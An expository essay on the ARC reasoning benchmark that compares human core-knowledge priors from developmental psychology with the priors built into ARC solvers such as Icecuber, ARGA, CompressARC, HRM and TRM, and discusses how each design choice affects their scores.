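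In 2006, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed Mundurukú children and adults sets of six images, five of which shared a geometrical property such as parallel lines or a right angle, and asked which image did not belong. Both groups did far better than chance, but they did poorly when the property was a transformation of one shape into another, such as a reflection. Reflections and rotations are among the most common operations in ARC. Four-month-old infants do seem to take in a pattern more quickly if it is symmetrical about a vertical axis, but noticing symmetry is easier than inferring from examples that a rule reflects its input. *Discrimination of Small Forms in a Deviant-Detection Paradigm by 10-month-old Infants* cites several studies in favour of a core system for Euclidean geometry but acknowledges that questions about its properties remain open.

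Some of people's intuitions about shapes may not be core knowledge in Spelke's sense, since she expects core systems to be ancient and common to many species. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021) asked viewers to find the odd one out among several four-sided figures. People, including preschool children and Himba adults in Namibia with little schooling, did better when the figures were regular, like squares and rectangles. Baboons learned the task but did no better with regular figures. A preference for squares over irregular shapes therefore appears to be widespread among people but not shared with other primates, and it would help a solver with ARC, where Chollet says regular shapes are more common.

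People's assumptions about a drawing also depend on how they describe it. Spelke discusses an experiment by Yi Lin and Moira Dillon in which people saw two connected line segments. People joined the ends when the researchers called the drawing an incomplete object, but continued it when the researchers called it an incomplete path or pattern. ARC supplies no description, so the solver has to choose one by comparing the demonstrations. Even a complete list of human priors would therefore not show which ones a person will apply to a given grid.

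### Taking the priors away from adults

None of these experiments measures how much a person's priors help with an unfamiliar task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by changing the appearance of a simple video game while leaving its rules alone. Some versions replaced recognisable items with plain blocks. Others disguised which parts of the screen were objects, or made things that behaved alike look different. Adults typically finished the original game in about two minutes, but took more than twenty when some of the visual information was masked. General assumptions, such as that objects matter and that similar-looking things behave alike, were critical to playing efficiently.

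The result supports Chollet's modest version of the match claim, in which a learner without suitable priors is at a disadvantage but not helpless. However, the researchers built a world in which the players' assumptions no longer helped, but the players still had them. A person used to relying on those assumptions may do worse there than a learner that never had them. The experiment also can't show whether the players were born with the assumptions or acquired them over decades of seeing things and playing games.

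### Innate or learned early

Twenty-five commentaries appeared with Spelke's summary of her book. Many commentators wanted her to posit more innate structure, while three commentaries argued that she had posited too much.

In her reply, she revises the definition so that a system is innate if it is present and working at the infant's first effective informational encounter with the things it represents. The best evidence for such systems comes from animals whose experience researchers can control. Newly hatched chicks, for example, recognise partly hidden objects. Early tests suggested that human newborns can't, and that infants learn to do so in their first four months. Then Eloisa Valenza and colleagues (2006) found that newborns do see a partly hidden rod as whole if it moves in rapid jumps instead of gliding. In his commentary on Spelke's summary, Giorgio Vallortigara explains that newborns'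 ability to see smooth motion is still immature, so the earlier tests could not reveal this ability. The finding is a good reply to the claim that infants must learn to see partly hidden moving objects as whole, but it doesn't show whether they must learn to do the same with still pictures.

Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler object to "rich interpretations" of simple looking times. Spelke answers that looking is a form of exploration and that reaching experiments have given the same results for objects. She adds that she attributes rather little to infants, whose object system cannot tell a duck from a shoe. The objection still has some force, because several explanations fit the same looking times. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes core knowledge as the strongest version of the hypothesis that infants look longer when an event violates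 an expectation about objects or agents. One can accept that infants have these expectations without accepting that they have a separate inborn system for each domain.

David Moore and David Lewkowicz want researchers to treat all of an infant's experience as potentially crucial until experiments rule it out. Spelke says no experiment can meet this standard, because none can remove every source of stimulation, and that it unfairly favors the view that infants learn everything. Vincent Reid suggests that learning before birth from light that enters the womb could explain part of the evidence. Spelke replies that rats and chicks raised in darkness perceive the world at least as well as human newborns do.

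Spelke is more cautious about some systems than others. She writes that it is hard to establish whether the number system is innate. The findings on social behaviour are less secure still. Researchers have reproduced newborn imitation only for movements of the mouth and tongue, and she thinks infants who reach for a helpful puppet may simply find it more interesting. ARC does not rely on social knowledge, so these weaknesses affect the theory of core knowledge more than ARC's puzzles.

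Even if Spelke is right about infants, their innate knowledge may be too general to supply much of what an ARC solver needs. Vallortigara describes chicks that are born with a preference for face-like patterns but are as attracted to a polecat's face as to a hen's. He argues that inborn assumptions have to be this loose because natural selection cannot prepare a chick for what its particular mother will look like, and that the chick learns the rest. He suggests that AI systems could likewise start with a few broad priors to guide their learning. On that model, Chollet's advice to hard-code core knowledge would be reasonable only for the broad starting assumptions. Neural networks trained on video have since acquired a form of object permanence that nobody programmed in, so some of those assumptions may also be learnable.

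In 2026, Chollet and colleagues replaced "innate" with "typically before age four", which avoids most of this dispute but weakens the boundary the list of priors was meant to set. By four, a child in a literate society can speak in sentences, has looked at hundreds of pictures and has had adults point out shapes, colours and numbers. Chollet excluded language and learned symbols from ARC because they are acquired, but an age limit of four does not separate them from the counting and picture-reading he allowed.

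## Solvers with the priors written in by hand

Spelke's work doesn't specify which assumptions a person will apply to a particular grid, but a programmer building an ARC solver has to choose which ones the solver will apply. To encode the assumption that the world contains objects, the programmer has to write a function that takes a grid and returns a list of objects. The best solvers in the early ARC competitions were built this way.

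### The program that won in 2020

Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, ran the first ARC competition in 2020, and more than 900 teams entered. Johan Sokrates Wind won under the name Icecuber, which is now also the name of his program. The program solved 20.6% of the private tasks without any machine learning.

Wind wrote 42 functions that each turn one grid into another, for example by cropping it, filling the interiors of objects or changing a colour. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, the total is 142 when counting the different versions of some functions, such as a version of the colour-erasing function for each colour. The program first standardises the task's colours and guesses the size of the output grid. It then applies every function to all the inputs at once, including the test input, and applies the functions again to the results, in chains of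 up to four.

The 142 functions can form about 407 million chains of four, but many chains produce the same result. For instance, turning a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, so the program doesn't pursue that chain. It may still produce ten million different results. If a chain turns every demonstration input into its output, the program has a candidate rule, which it has already applied to the test input. If no chain does, a routine called the greedy stacker lays several results on top of one another like transparencies, each time adding the one that best matches the cells still unexplained. The program then ranks its candidates by a rough measure of complexity and submits the top three.

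This solver is very close to the one Chollet had sketched a year earlier. The priors are in the functions, since filling an interior requires a distinction between inside and outside, and stacking results presupposes that a picture consists of things lying over a background. The search is nothing like what a person does.

Wind's functions came largely from ARC itself, since he built the language on solutions he wrote by hand for 100 hard tasks. Most solvers manage two to four times as many of the public training tasks as of the harder public evaluation tasks, but Icecuber solved 209 of the 400 training tasks and 160 of the 400 evaluation tasks. The 2024 paper suggests that Wind's use of hard tasks partly explains this smaller gap. Icecuber solved 20.6% of the private tasks, only about half its share of the public evaluation tasks, though the private ones may also have been harder. Some of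 what looks like built-in knowledge in Icecuber is therefore knowledge that Wind gained by studying ARC.

### A task as a three-step program

The same paper introduces PeARL, a language of 77 basic operations, or primitives, many of them adapted from Icecuber. It can express some tasks very briefly. Suppose that each input contains several separate shapes, and the output is the largest shape with its mirror image attached on the right. The test input contains a single red cell, a pair of green cells, and a blue L made of a column of three cells with a foot at the bottom right. In PeARL's primitives, the rule is

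`mirrorX(pickmax_count(ic_splitall(grid)))`

and it runs from the inside out.

| Primitive | Prior | Result on the test input |
|---|---|---|
| `ic_splitall` | Objectness | Three small grids, one for each shape |
| `pickmax_count` | Counting | The small grid with the most coloured cells, which holds the blue L |
| `mirrorX` | Geometry | The L joined to its mirror image, making a blue U three rows high and four columns wide |

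If all 77 primitives are equally likely, naming one takes about 6.3 bits and naming a rule made of three takes about 19. There are only 456,533 sequences of three primitives, and a computer can quickly try the valid ones. Many are invalid because they give a primitive the wrong type of input. For example, `mirrorX` needs a grid and can't work on a list.

Removing a primitive doesn't necessarily stop a solver from expressing a rule, but it makes the program longer. PeARL has no primitive for finding the perimeter of an object, so the search program drew a border twice and kept only what overlapped the original image. Adding primitives makes every task take longer to search, whether or not the task needs them. With 100 primitives instead of 77, there would be a million three-step sequences, more than twice as many. A designer who adds a prior is therefore assuming that enough tasks will use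 it to justify the longer search.

A system can also extend its own language. The researchers searched for PeARL programs with DreamCoder, which finds pieces that recur in the programs it has already found and turns them into new primitives. This would be a way to learn priors instead of writing them by hand, but here it helped only a little, perhaps because PeARL's hand-written primitives were already so powerful. Sometimes it made results worse, because the new primitives were easy for the search to use, so later solutions grew longer and more of them failed on the test input. A small neural network that predicted which primitives a task would need helped much more, almost doubling the number of tasks solved in the same time.

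DreamCoder with PeARL solved 70 of the 400 training tasks. Icecuber, which uses a quite different search method but similar primitives, had solved 94% of those 70. GPT-4, a language model with no grid language, solved 85 training tasks but only 37% of the ones DreamCoder solved. This was some evidence, even before the large gains of recent years, that there was another way to solve ARC tasks.

### Languages built around objects

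A solver of this kind can fail because its language cannot express the rule, because the search runs out of time, or because it finds a program that fits the demonstrations but gets the test wrong. Michael Hodel's arc-dsl addresses only the first problem. It consists of composable grid transformations and hand-written solutions to ARC tasks. Santilli notes in *arc dsl* that it does not appear to contain any program search. Hodel's solutions show that a fixed set of transformations can express the rules of many ARC tasks when a person writes the programs, but not that a machine could find the same programs or that the set would cover tasks Hodel had not seen.

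*Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022) presents ARGA, a solver built around objects. The paper cites a finding by Acquaviva and colleagues that half of the phrases people use when they solve ARC tasks in words are about detecting objects. ARGA turns each grid into a graph whose nodes are objects, and links any two objects that have cells in the same row or column. Its programs act on whole objects instead of individual cells. In one task, grey objects with six cells become red and all other grey objects become blue. ARGA's program first turns every object that doesn't have six cells blue, then turns the six-cell objects red.

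ARGA needs several definitions of an object. In one task, red columns move up until they hit a blue object, and some of the columns touch each other. If an object is any connected group of cells of one colour, touching columns merge and the program can't move them separately. Connecting cells only vertically keeps the columns separate. ARGA also treats an object as whole when another object covers part of it, which directly implements Chollet's persistence prior.

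ARGA shortens its search by extracting constraints from the demonstrations. If none of the objects change position, it discards every operation that would move one. Xu, Khalil and Sanner tested it on 160 tasks that involve recolouring, moving or extending objects. ARGA solved 57 of them with only 11 transformations and 4 basic filters for selecting objects, while Icecuber solved 64. On the tasks it solved, ARGA tried about a thousandth as many candidates as Icecuber. A good notion of an object evidently saves much searching in tasks about objects. In the comparison published with PeARL, however, ARGA solved only 10 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, against Icecuber's 160.

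### Priors built into a network

A developer can also build a prior into the structure of a neural network, as Atzeni and colleagues did for geometry with LATFORMER. When a network with standard attention produces an output cell, it assigns a weight to every input cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 weights for a 3×3 grid. To mirror the grid from left to right, the network has to copy the top-right input cell into the top-left output cell, ignoring the other eight input cells, and do the same for every other mirrored position. A standard network has to learn this pattern from examples, and on a 30×30 grid the pattern has 810,000 weights.

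Atzeni and colleagues proved that for every symmetry of a grid there is a mask, a table that suppresses all the weights except the right ones. A smaller network inside LATFORMER generates these masks, so LATFORMER only has to learn which symmetry is right. This is why it needs a hundred times fewer training examples. It also solved some ARC tasks, which Atzeni and colleagues called the first evidence that deep learning could be used on ARC.

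Vision transformers, which are networks designed for images, gave a similar result in the 2024 ViTARC study. A plain vision transformer failed on many individual ARC tasks even after training on a very large number of examples of the same task. It did much better when given two-dimensional positions and information about objects. This goes further than LATFORMER's result, because a large amount of data did not make up for the missing structure. However, the study covers one type of network with one kind of training. The two-dimensional position of a cell is also a much weaker assumption than anything on Chollet's list, since a learner needs it just to know what a grid is.

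### Objects described in text

Priors can also go into the input. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 50 ARC tasks that ARGA had already solved, writing the grids as text with a word or a digit for each cell's colour. GPT-4 solved 13 and correctly explained only three of those. When the researchers used ARGA to describe the grids as objects instead, GPT-4 solved 23.

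They attribute the poor results partly to the way text flattens a grid. Neighbouring cells in a row are also neighbours in the text, but on a grid ten cells wide, a cell and the one below it are ten cells apart in the text. When they rotated tasks with clearly horizontal or vertical objects by 90 degrees, GPT-4 did considerably worse on the vertical versions, although a person would hardly notice the difference. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* similarly reports that GPT-4 solved 32 public evaluation tasks, up from 15, when it could also attempt rotated and transposed versions of each task, though part of that gain must come from having three attempts instead of one.

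To remove the problem of vertical layout, Xu and colleagues made a set of tasks called 1D-ARC, in which every grid is a single row. GPT-4 did better on these than on the ordinary tasks but was still far from perfect. When it was also given descriptions of the objects, its scores were near-perfect on many types of task. GPT-4 therefore had trouble grouping cells, or at least reasoning about the groups, as well as tracking what lay above and below a cell.

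The choice of tasks favoured the object descriptions, since ARGA had already solved all 50 using its way of finding objects. But Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern on the full training set, so the choice is less likely to explain the whole effect. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a 2023 model that could not yet take images as input, and its result does not show what later models need.

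*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a more elaborate way to encode objects. The solver represents every property and value as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. An operation called binding joins a property to its value, such as "colour" to "blue", and adding several of these pairs together gives one vector for the whole object. Binding that vector with the inverse of "colour" approximately recovers "blue". Binding two positions gives the encoding of their sum, so the solver can move an object two columns to the right by binding its position with the vector for that shift. It does not have to learn from examples what moving means.

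The developers wanted a solver that resembles human thinking. On 1D-ARC it scored 83.1%, more than GPT-4, with far less computation. On ARC itself it solved 10.8% of the training tasks and 3.0% of the evaluation tasks, in results the developers call preliminary. Icecuber, which blindly tries millions of combinations of functions, had solved about half of the training tasks and 40% of the evaluation tasks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Wind had shaped Icecuber's functions around ARC tasks, but it suggests that how closely a solver imitates human thinking is a poor predictor of its score.

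### What the hand-written lists left out

The best evidence on what happens when developers add missing priors comes from FairlySymbolic, a 2026 solver by Favole and colleagues. Like ARGA, it represents grids as graphs of objects. ARGA chooses from a few fixed definitions of an object, whereas FairlySymbolic evolves a parser that divides the grid into objects, together with a program that changes them and a component that draws the output. The solver makes random changes to a population of candidates and combines them, and the candidates that come closest to matching the demonstrations are more likely to survive.

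In one task, coloured dots move towards a grey bar until they touch it and then turn grey. FairlySymbolic solved it with two rules. The first slides every other object towards the largest one until something blocks its path, and the second turns everything grey except the background. The program contains no concept of a bar, but it gives the correct answer because the bar is the largest object in the grid.

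Favole and colleagues began with a language based on general considerations about what ARC tasks might need. They tested it on ConceptARC, a set of simpler tasks that Moskvichev and colleagues had sorted into 16 concepts. Their solver, FairlySymbolic, solved 36.9% of the test inputs but only 6.7% of those about counting, even though counting is one of the four priors on Chollet's list. The team added whatever was missing until the solver reached 99.4%. By then, it had 55 types of action and 44 settings for dividing up a grid.

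These additions also helped on ARC, raising the number of public evaluation tasks the solver got right from 73 to 110 out of 400. On the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, however, it solved 3 both before and after the additions. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, surveyed 82 approaches and found that for every kind of solver, scores fall by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. FairlySymbolic's score fell by a factor of eleven, from 27.5% to 2.5%.

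One explanation is that the list was still missing concepts. Favole and colleagues describe a task in which a grey region acts as a legend that shows which colour belongs to which object. FairlySymbolic has no direct way to represent a legend. It found a program that reproduced both demonstrations by selecting and recolouring objects but did not capture how the legend worked. The designers could add an operation for legends, as they did for counting, but ARC-AGI-2 tasks would probably need other operations that nobody had thought of.

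The other explanation is that the solver had most of the concepts but couldn't combine them reliably. Among programs that fitted all the demonstrations of an ARC training task, 95% of those with one rule also solved the test, compared with 47% of those with four or more. A longer program has more ways to fit the demonstrations by accident, though Favole and colleagues point out that longer programs may also belong to harder tasks. Raising the time limit for each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation task from 14 minutes to 64 let the solver reproduce the demonstrations of 10 tasks instead of 7, but it still solved only 3.

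In another failure, the solver had inferred that lines extend from isolated cells towards other objects. This rule fit all four demonstrations, but the test input had additional cells in the path of the lines, so the program connected things it should have left apart. No demonstration covered this case. Adding operations would not have solved the problem, because the solver already had a rule that fit the demonstrations and lacked a basis for choosing a different one.

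Both explanations count against the idea that ARC's four priors are enough to solve it. The list names the priors briefly and leaves most of the detail to a solver's designers. "Objectness" became five ways of splitting a grid in PeARL and 44 settings in FairlySymbolic, and the designers worked out what to include by looking at puzzles. The four priors may already cover legends, if reading one only requires matching colours and positions, but the solver would still need to know how to combine the priors, which the list does not explain.

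The same history weakens the case for hard-coding. In all these projects, people learned from ARC-like tasks which assumptions were useful and then wrote them into a program. The results show that such assumptions can greatly help a particular learner, as they did GPT-4 and the vision transformer, but they give no reason to think that a person, rather than a program, has to learn them.

Later solvers have mostly relied on training, but their developers have kept some built-in structure. In the 2025 competition, which used ARC-AGI-2, the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% with a system that relied heavily on artificially generated data, according to Chollet and colleagues. The second-place team scored 16.53% with a language model modified for two-dimensional grids. In *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026) combine a transformer that adapts to each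 task with what they call "structure-aware priors". Even CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzles, has layers that its developers designed by hand. General-purpose commercial models had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1 by February 2026 (Vahdati and colleagues), far above the score of any solver built on a hand-written grid language.

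## Small networks trained only on the puzzles

A network that starts from random weights and trains only on ARC puzzles can get its assumptions only from its design or from the puzzles, which makes it easier to find out what a solver needs in advance. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, is the most extreme case. It trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, with the answer removed, and starts again from random weights for each new puzzle.

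The network has 76,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With two guesses per puzzle, it solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard network for processing images, on one puzzle at a time. It solved three of the 400 evaluation puzzles (0.75%).

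### How a short description fills in a missing grid

Liao and Gu treat a puzzle as data to compress. Suppose someone has to write the shortest program that prints every grid in a puzzle, with any grid accepted as the test output. Storing the inputs and the rule usually takes less space than storing every known grid cell by cell. Exempting the test input from the rule would take extra instructions, so the shortest program applies the rule there too.

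Nobody can search through all programs, so CompressARC uses a fixed template and adjusts the numbers in it. The template draws a collection of random numbers, called z, and passes them through the network, which gives every cell of every grid a probability for each colour. The network generates the inputs as well as the outputs. Training changes its weights and the distribution of z to reduce a loss with two terms:

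L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted colours, known grids).

The KL term measures how much information z carries. A number in z adds nothing to this term if its distribution is standard normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Narrowing the standard deviation to 1/8 without moving the mean adds about 2.3 bits. The cross-entropy term is the reconstruction error, the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions. A known cell adds 1 bit if the network gave its true colour a probability of 1/2, about 10 bits if the probability was 1/1000, and almost nothing if it was close to 1. The test output is not included in this term. In practice, Liao and Gu weight the reconstruction error more heavily than the KL term.

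The network could reproduce the known grids perfectly by storing every cell in z, but the KL term would then be large. The term is smaller if the network stores a piece of information once and uses it for several grids. The network generates the missing output from the same z and weights, so this shared information shapes that output too.

However, the loss leaves out the length of the weights. At 32 bits each, 76,000 weights take up 2.4 million bits, roughly a thousand times as much as all the grids in a typical puzzle. Liao and Gu admit that this omission is "somewhat reckless". In one of their examples, where the rule is to fill in the smallest box around a red shape, some information about the puzzle seems to have moved from z into the weights during training. Since the loss doesn't count information stored in the weights, the preference for short descriptions cannot fully explain why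 the network finds the right answers, and the network's design must also matter.

### One puzzle from start to finish

In a puzzle that Liao and Gu call "Color the Boxes", light blue lines divide each grid into nine boxes. In the outputs, the corner boxes are black and the middle one is magenta. The top box is red, the bottom one blue, the right one green and the left one yellow.

After 50 training steps, the network's answer had the light blue lines in the right places and roughly the same average colour everywhere else. After 150 steps, neighbouring cells had similar colours. By step 200, the answer had patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and its corners were black. By step 350, the four side boxes had the correct colours but untidy edges, and the middle showed a trace of magenta. By step 1,500, the answer was right apart from occasional errors. To filter these out, CompressARC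 submits the answers that came up most often during training, giving less weight to early and uncertain ones.

Liao and Gu then examined what information remained in the 18 tables that make up z, each for a different combination of example, colour, direction, row and column. In 14 of them, the information had fallen to zero. Of the other four, one identified the rows with dividing lines in each example, another did the same for columns, and a third recorded which colour went with which direction. A person might summarise the puzzle in much the same way. The colour key is the same in every example, so the network can store it once and use it for the missing grid too.

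This run was lucky, because the information in the table of colours and directions almost fell to zero before recovering at about step 200. In some repeats, the information in one of the four necessary tables did fall to zero, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the answer. The loss may therefore be lower for the correct answer even when training doesn't reach it. With 1,000 guesses per puzzle instead of two, CompressARC would have solved 33.75% of the evaluation puzzles, so for about one puzzle in seven it generated the right grid but ranked it too low.

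### What Liao and Gu supplied

CompressARC has no pretraining, but Liao and Gu built many assumptions into its architecture. For example, the network could store a table of colours and directions because they had designed it to hold one. They describe the architecture as heavily engineered, and they used the training puzzles to help design it.

The most general of these is equivariance. If every grid in a puzzle is rotated by 90 degrees, or red and blue are swapped throughout, the network's computations change in the same way. Liao and Gu built this in for rotations, reflections, permutations of the colours and the order of the examples. By default, all these versions of a puzzle are equally probable, and the network needs bits in z to treat one colour or direction differently from another. This holds whatever the weights are, so the difference can't be stored in the weights instead. Equivariance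 therefore makes up for part of what the loss leaves out.

The 2×2 task from the ARC Prize guide shows how this might help. The left-column rule depends on one particular side of the grid. An equivariant network treats all four sides alike, so specifying one should take about two bits. The intended rule, to fill the grid with whichever colour is not black, should not need those bits because it doesn't refer to a side.

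Black is an exception to the equal treatment of colours. Liao and Gu leave it out of the network's list of colours and handle it separately, because it is the background in many puzzles. The program also excludes colours that appear nowhere in the puzzle. Before training, it checks whether each output is the same size as its input, or whether all the outputs are the same size, and if so it fixes the size of the answer to match.

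The layers contain other assumptions. One layer shifts a grid by a single cell. Another carries the highest value found so far along a row, column or diagonal, so that 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 1, 1, 1. This lets a coloured cell affect distant cells, which is useful for drawing a line from a dot to the edge. Both layers work in eight directions. When the network passes information between directions, it multiplies that information by a number that Liao and Gu chose: 1 for the same or the opposite direction, 0.4 for a right angle, and 0.2 for 45 or 135 degrees.

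The U-Net lacked both these layers and the compression loss. It learned to turn inputs into outputs directly, and it automatically failed every puzzle where the grid changed size. The gap between 0.75% and 20% therefore shows that CompressARC's design as a whole helps a great deal, but not how much of the gain comes from compression and how much from the built-in assumptions.

### Its abilities and the ARC priors

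Liao and Gu list abilities they found CompressARC has or lacks, with an example puzzle for each. The table below sorts most of these under the four ARC priors, though some could fit more than one.

| ARC prior | Able | Unable |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | Fill in missing areas, find cells of the same colour, find adjacent cells, identify parts of a shape | Duplicate an image |
| Goal-directedness | Nothing listed | Plan, simulate an agent |
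| Numbers and counting | Nothing listed | Count |
| Geometry and topology | Crop, join dots with straight or diagonal lines, move a shape a short distance | Move a shape further, rotate, reflect or rescale it, detect whether cells are connected |

CompressARC seems to lack two of the four priors and much of a third, but it still solves a fifth of the evaluation puzzles. This shows that a solver can get a substantial score without all four priors, and that different puzzles require different ones. Some puzzles still depend on counting, and these are presumably among the ones CompressARC fails to solve.

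Rotation equivariance ensures that if the whole puzzle is turned, the answer turns with it. A network with this property built in still cannot rotate a shape within a puzzle, because equivariance does not provide an operation that copies a shape from the input and turns it.

Some of the failures have little to do with the ARC priors. CompressARC can't repeat an operation many times in a row or extend patterns over long distances. In one training puzzle, a pattern has to grow from the edge of the grid towards the middle. CompressARC continues it correctly for a short distance and then guesses.

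Liao and Gu believe that each ability comes from particular layers they designed to provide it. This is plausible, since the layer that carries values along a line could help to join dots. But the list is based on which puzzles were solved and unsolved, not on a controlled ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure what the system loses. Another reason for caution is that a layer they designed to copy shapes to new places worked on toy puzzles but not well enough on ARC's training puzzles, so they dropped it.

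### Sharing weights between puzzles

Liao and Gu suggest training one set of weights on all the puzzles together, but they did not test this because it would have slowed their research. Other small networks do use one set of weights for all the puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network of 27 million parameters that scored 40.3% on the public evaluation puzzles. HRM revises its answer repeatedly, and it has one part that updates more often than another, a design inspired by the brain.

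Wang and colleagues trained HRM on the training puzzles, including their test answers, and on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation puzzles, without their test answers. Another 160 tasks from ConceptARC brought the total to 960, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model also trained on copies of the puzzles with the grids rotated, reflected or shifted and the colours changed.

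HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize ran it on hidden puzzles. The foundation also tested an ordinary transformer of the same size, which came within about five percentage points of HRM, so the brain-inspired structure made little difference. Revision mattered more, since allowing one revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes scored twice as high as one.

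In another of these experiments, more relevant to the ARC priors, ARC Prize left out the training set and ConceptARC and trained HRM only on the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation puzzles. The score fell from 41% to 31%. If the training set is meant to teach core knowledge, that teaching and the ConceptARC tasks together accounted for only about a quarter of HRM's score.

HRM could still apply what it learned from one evaluation puzzle to another, so the remaining 31% does not show what a network can do with one puzzle alone. ARC Prize expects a separate HRM trained on each puzzle to score close to CompressARC, but did not have time to try it. Chollet and colleagues nonetheless group HRM with CompressARC as a method that fits a network to a task "using only examples of that task", which is true of CompressARC but not of HRM as Wang and colleagues trained it.

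Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer in place of HRM, and report that it matched CompressARC on ARC-AGI-1. The transformer lacked CompressARC's special layers and built-in equivariance, but it learned from many more puzzles and their altered copies. This result is evidence against the claim that developers must hard-code such assumptions, at least to score about 20%. It also fits Chollet's more modest claim about efficiency, since the transformer needed hundreds of puzzles to reach the score CompressARC reached by training on one at a time.

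### An identifier in place of the demonstrations

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced an even smaller successor to HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a current answer and a separate working state. It updates the working state several times, using the input grid and the current answer, and then uses the working state to improve the answer. It does this for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 44.6% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM.

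Both networks use demonstrations quite differently from a person. For each test input, they receive only the input grid and an identifier for the puzzle, without the demonstration pairs. They are instead trained on the demonstrations beforehand, as separate grid pairs labelled with that identifier. Training adjusts both the network's weights and a list of numbers for each identifier.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) took a trained TRM that solved 40% of the evaluation puzzles and replaced each puzzle's identifier with a blank one or another puzzle's, leaving the inputs unchanged. In both cases it solved none. They suggest that the identifier acts as a key that retrieves a small program for the puzzle, but note that they did not look inside the network to check. The result does not mean that TRM had memorised the answers, since it never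 trained on them.

Because of the identifiers, these networks can't solve a new puzzle without further training. Someone who wanted to instruct one by demonstration would have to train it on that demonstration first. The scores are also weak evidence about whether such a network can infer a rule from three examples without altered copies, because it normally trains on hundreds of versions of each example.

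### Altered copies as assumptions

TRM trains on 1,000 altered copies of each ARC puzzle, a technique called augmentation. The alterations combine colour permutations, rotations, reflections and shifts. At test time, TRM solves the altered versions, reverses the alterations and takes a vote among the answers. HRM does the same.

ARC Prize found that augmentation during training was critical for HRM, although 300 copies worked almost as well as 1,000, and even 30 came within 4% of the best result. Using fewer versions in the final vote did less harm than using fewer in training. The vote seems to matter more for TRM. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM solved 29.25% of the puzzles when it answered only the original version once, and 40% when it voted over 1,000 versions. They also trained TRM with and without augmentation, but only for the first 0.3% of the normal schedule. Neither network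 could solve more than a few puzzles by then, so the comparison does not show how augmentation affects a fully trained TRM.

Each kind of augmentation builds in an assumption about ARC. Permuting the colours builds in the assumption that a rule about red and blue is no more likely than the same rule about green and yellow, and rotating a puzzle does the same for rules about the left side and the top. Liao and Gu built essentially these assumptions into CompressARC's structure, but HRM and TRM learn them from the copies. The vote then removes some errors that depend on how a puzzle is presented. For example, if a network handles rows better than columns, its mistakes will tend to differ between a puzzle and a rotated copy, whereas correct answers will agree.

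People chose these augmentations because they know how ARC's designers use colours and directions. In that sense the augmentations are a human prior that a network would otherwise have to learn. But they are much weaker than the priors on Chollet's list. They don't convey that objects persist, that quantities matter or that a line might be heading for a target. Even for geometry, a rotated copy shows only that a whole puzzle can be turned, not that turning a shape could be the rule.

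Augmentation probably makes a network less like a person in how it treats direction. Someone who sees loose blocks at the top of a grid may expect them to fall, but a network trained equally on all four orientations has no bias towards any direction until the demonstrations favour one. If the rule is that things fall, both can learn it from the examples, but they might choose different rules when the examples are ambiguous.

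Training only on ARC data removes the influence of the internet, and most of the specifically human content in these networks must therefore come from the puzzles. People designed almost all of them, and the ConceptARC tasks deliberately illustrate concepts such as counting. A network could learn from hundreds of these puzzles that connected cells of one colour often move together, even if its designers hadn't programmed in any concept of an object.

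### Treating a grid as a picture

A network's architecture can also contain assumptions. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM with attention and with a simpler component that learns a fixed weight for every pair of positions. The version with attention scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, while the simpler version scored 29.6% and 2.4%. She thinks this is likely because attention has more suitable built-in biases and the simpler component has too much capacity on large grids.

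The order reversed on very difficult Sudoku puzzles, where the simpler version scored 87.4% and the version with attention scored 74.7%. A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells with fixed relations between them, so learning a weight for each pair of positions makes sense. In ARC, the same shape can appear anywhere. Neither design is better for all puzzles, as one would expect from the No Free Lunch theorem.

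*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats ARC as a problem of turning one image into another. Its solver enlarges each grid by a random amount and places it at a random position on a larger canvas. A standard vision network then predicts a colour for every pixel. The random changes train the network to apply a rule regardless of the picture's size or position.

The network, a vision transformer or a U-Net, adds two assumptions. Locality means nearby pixels belong together, and translation invariance means the network processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Both come from work on photographs and other images. Locality partly resembles Chollet's cohesion prior, which groups cells that touch, but it doesn't include the idea of an object that persists or collides with others.

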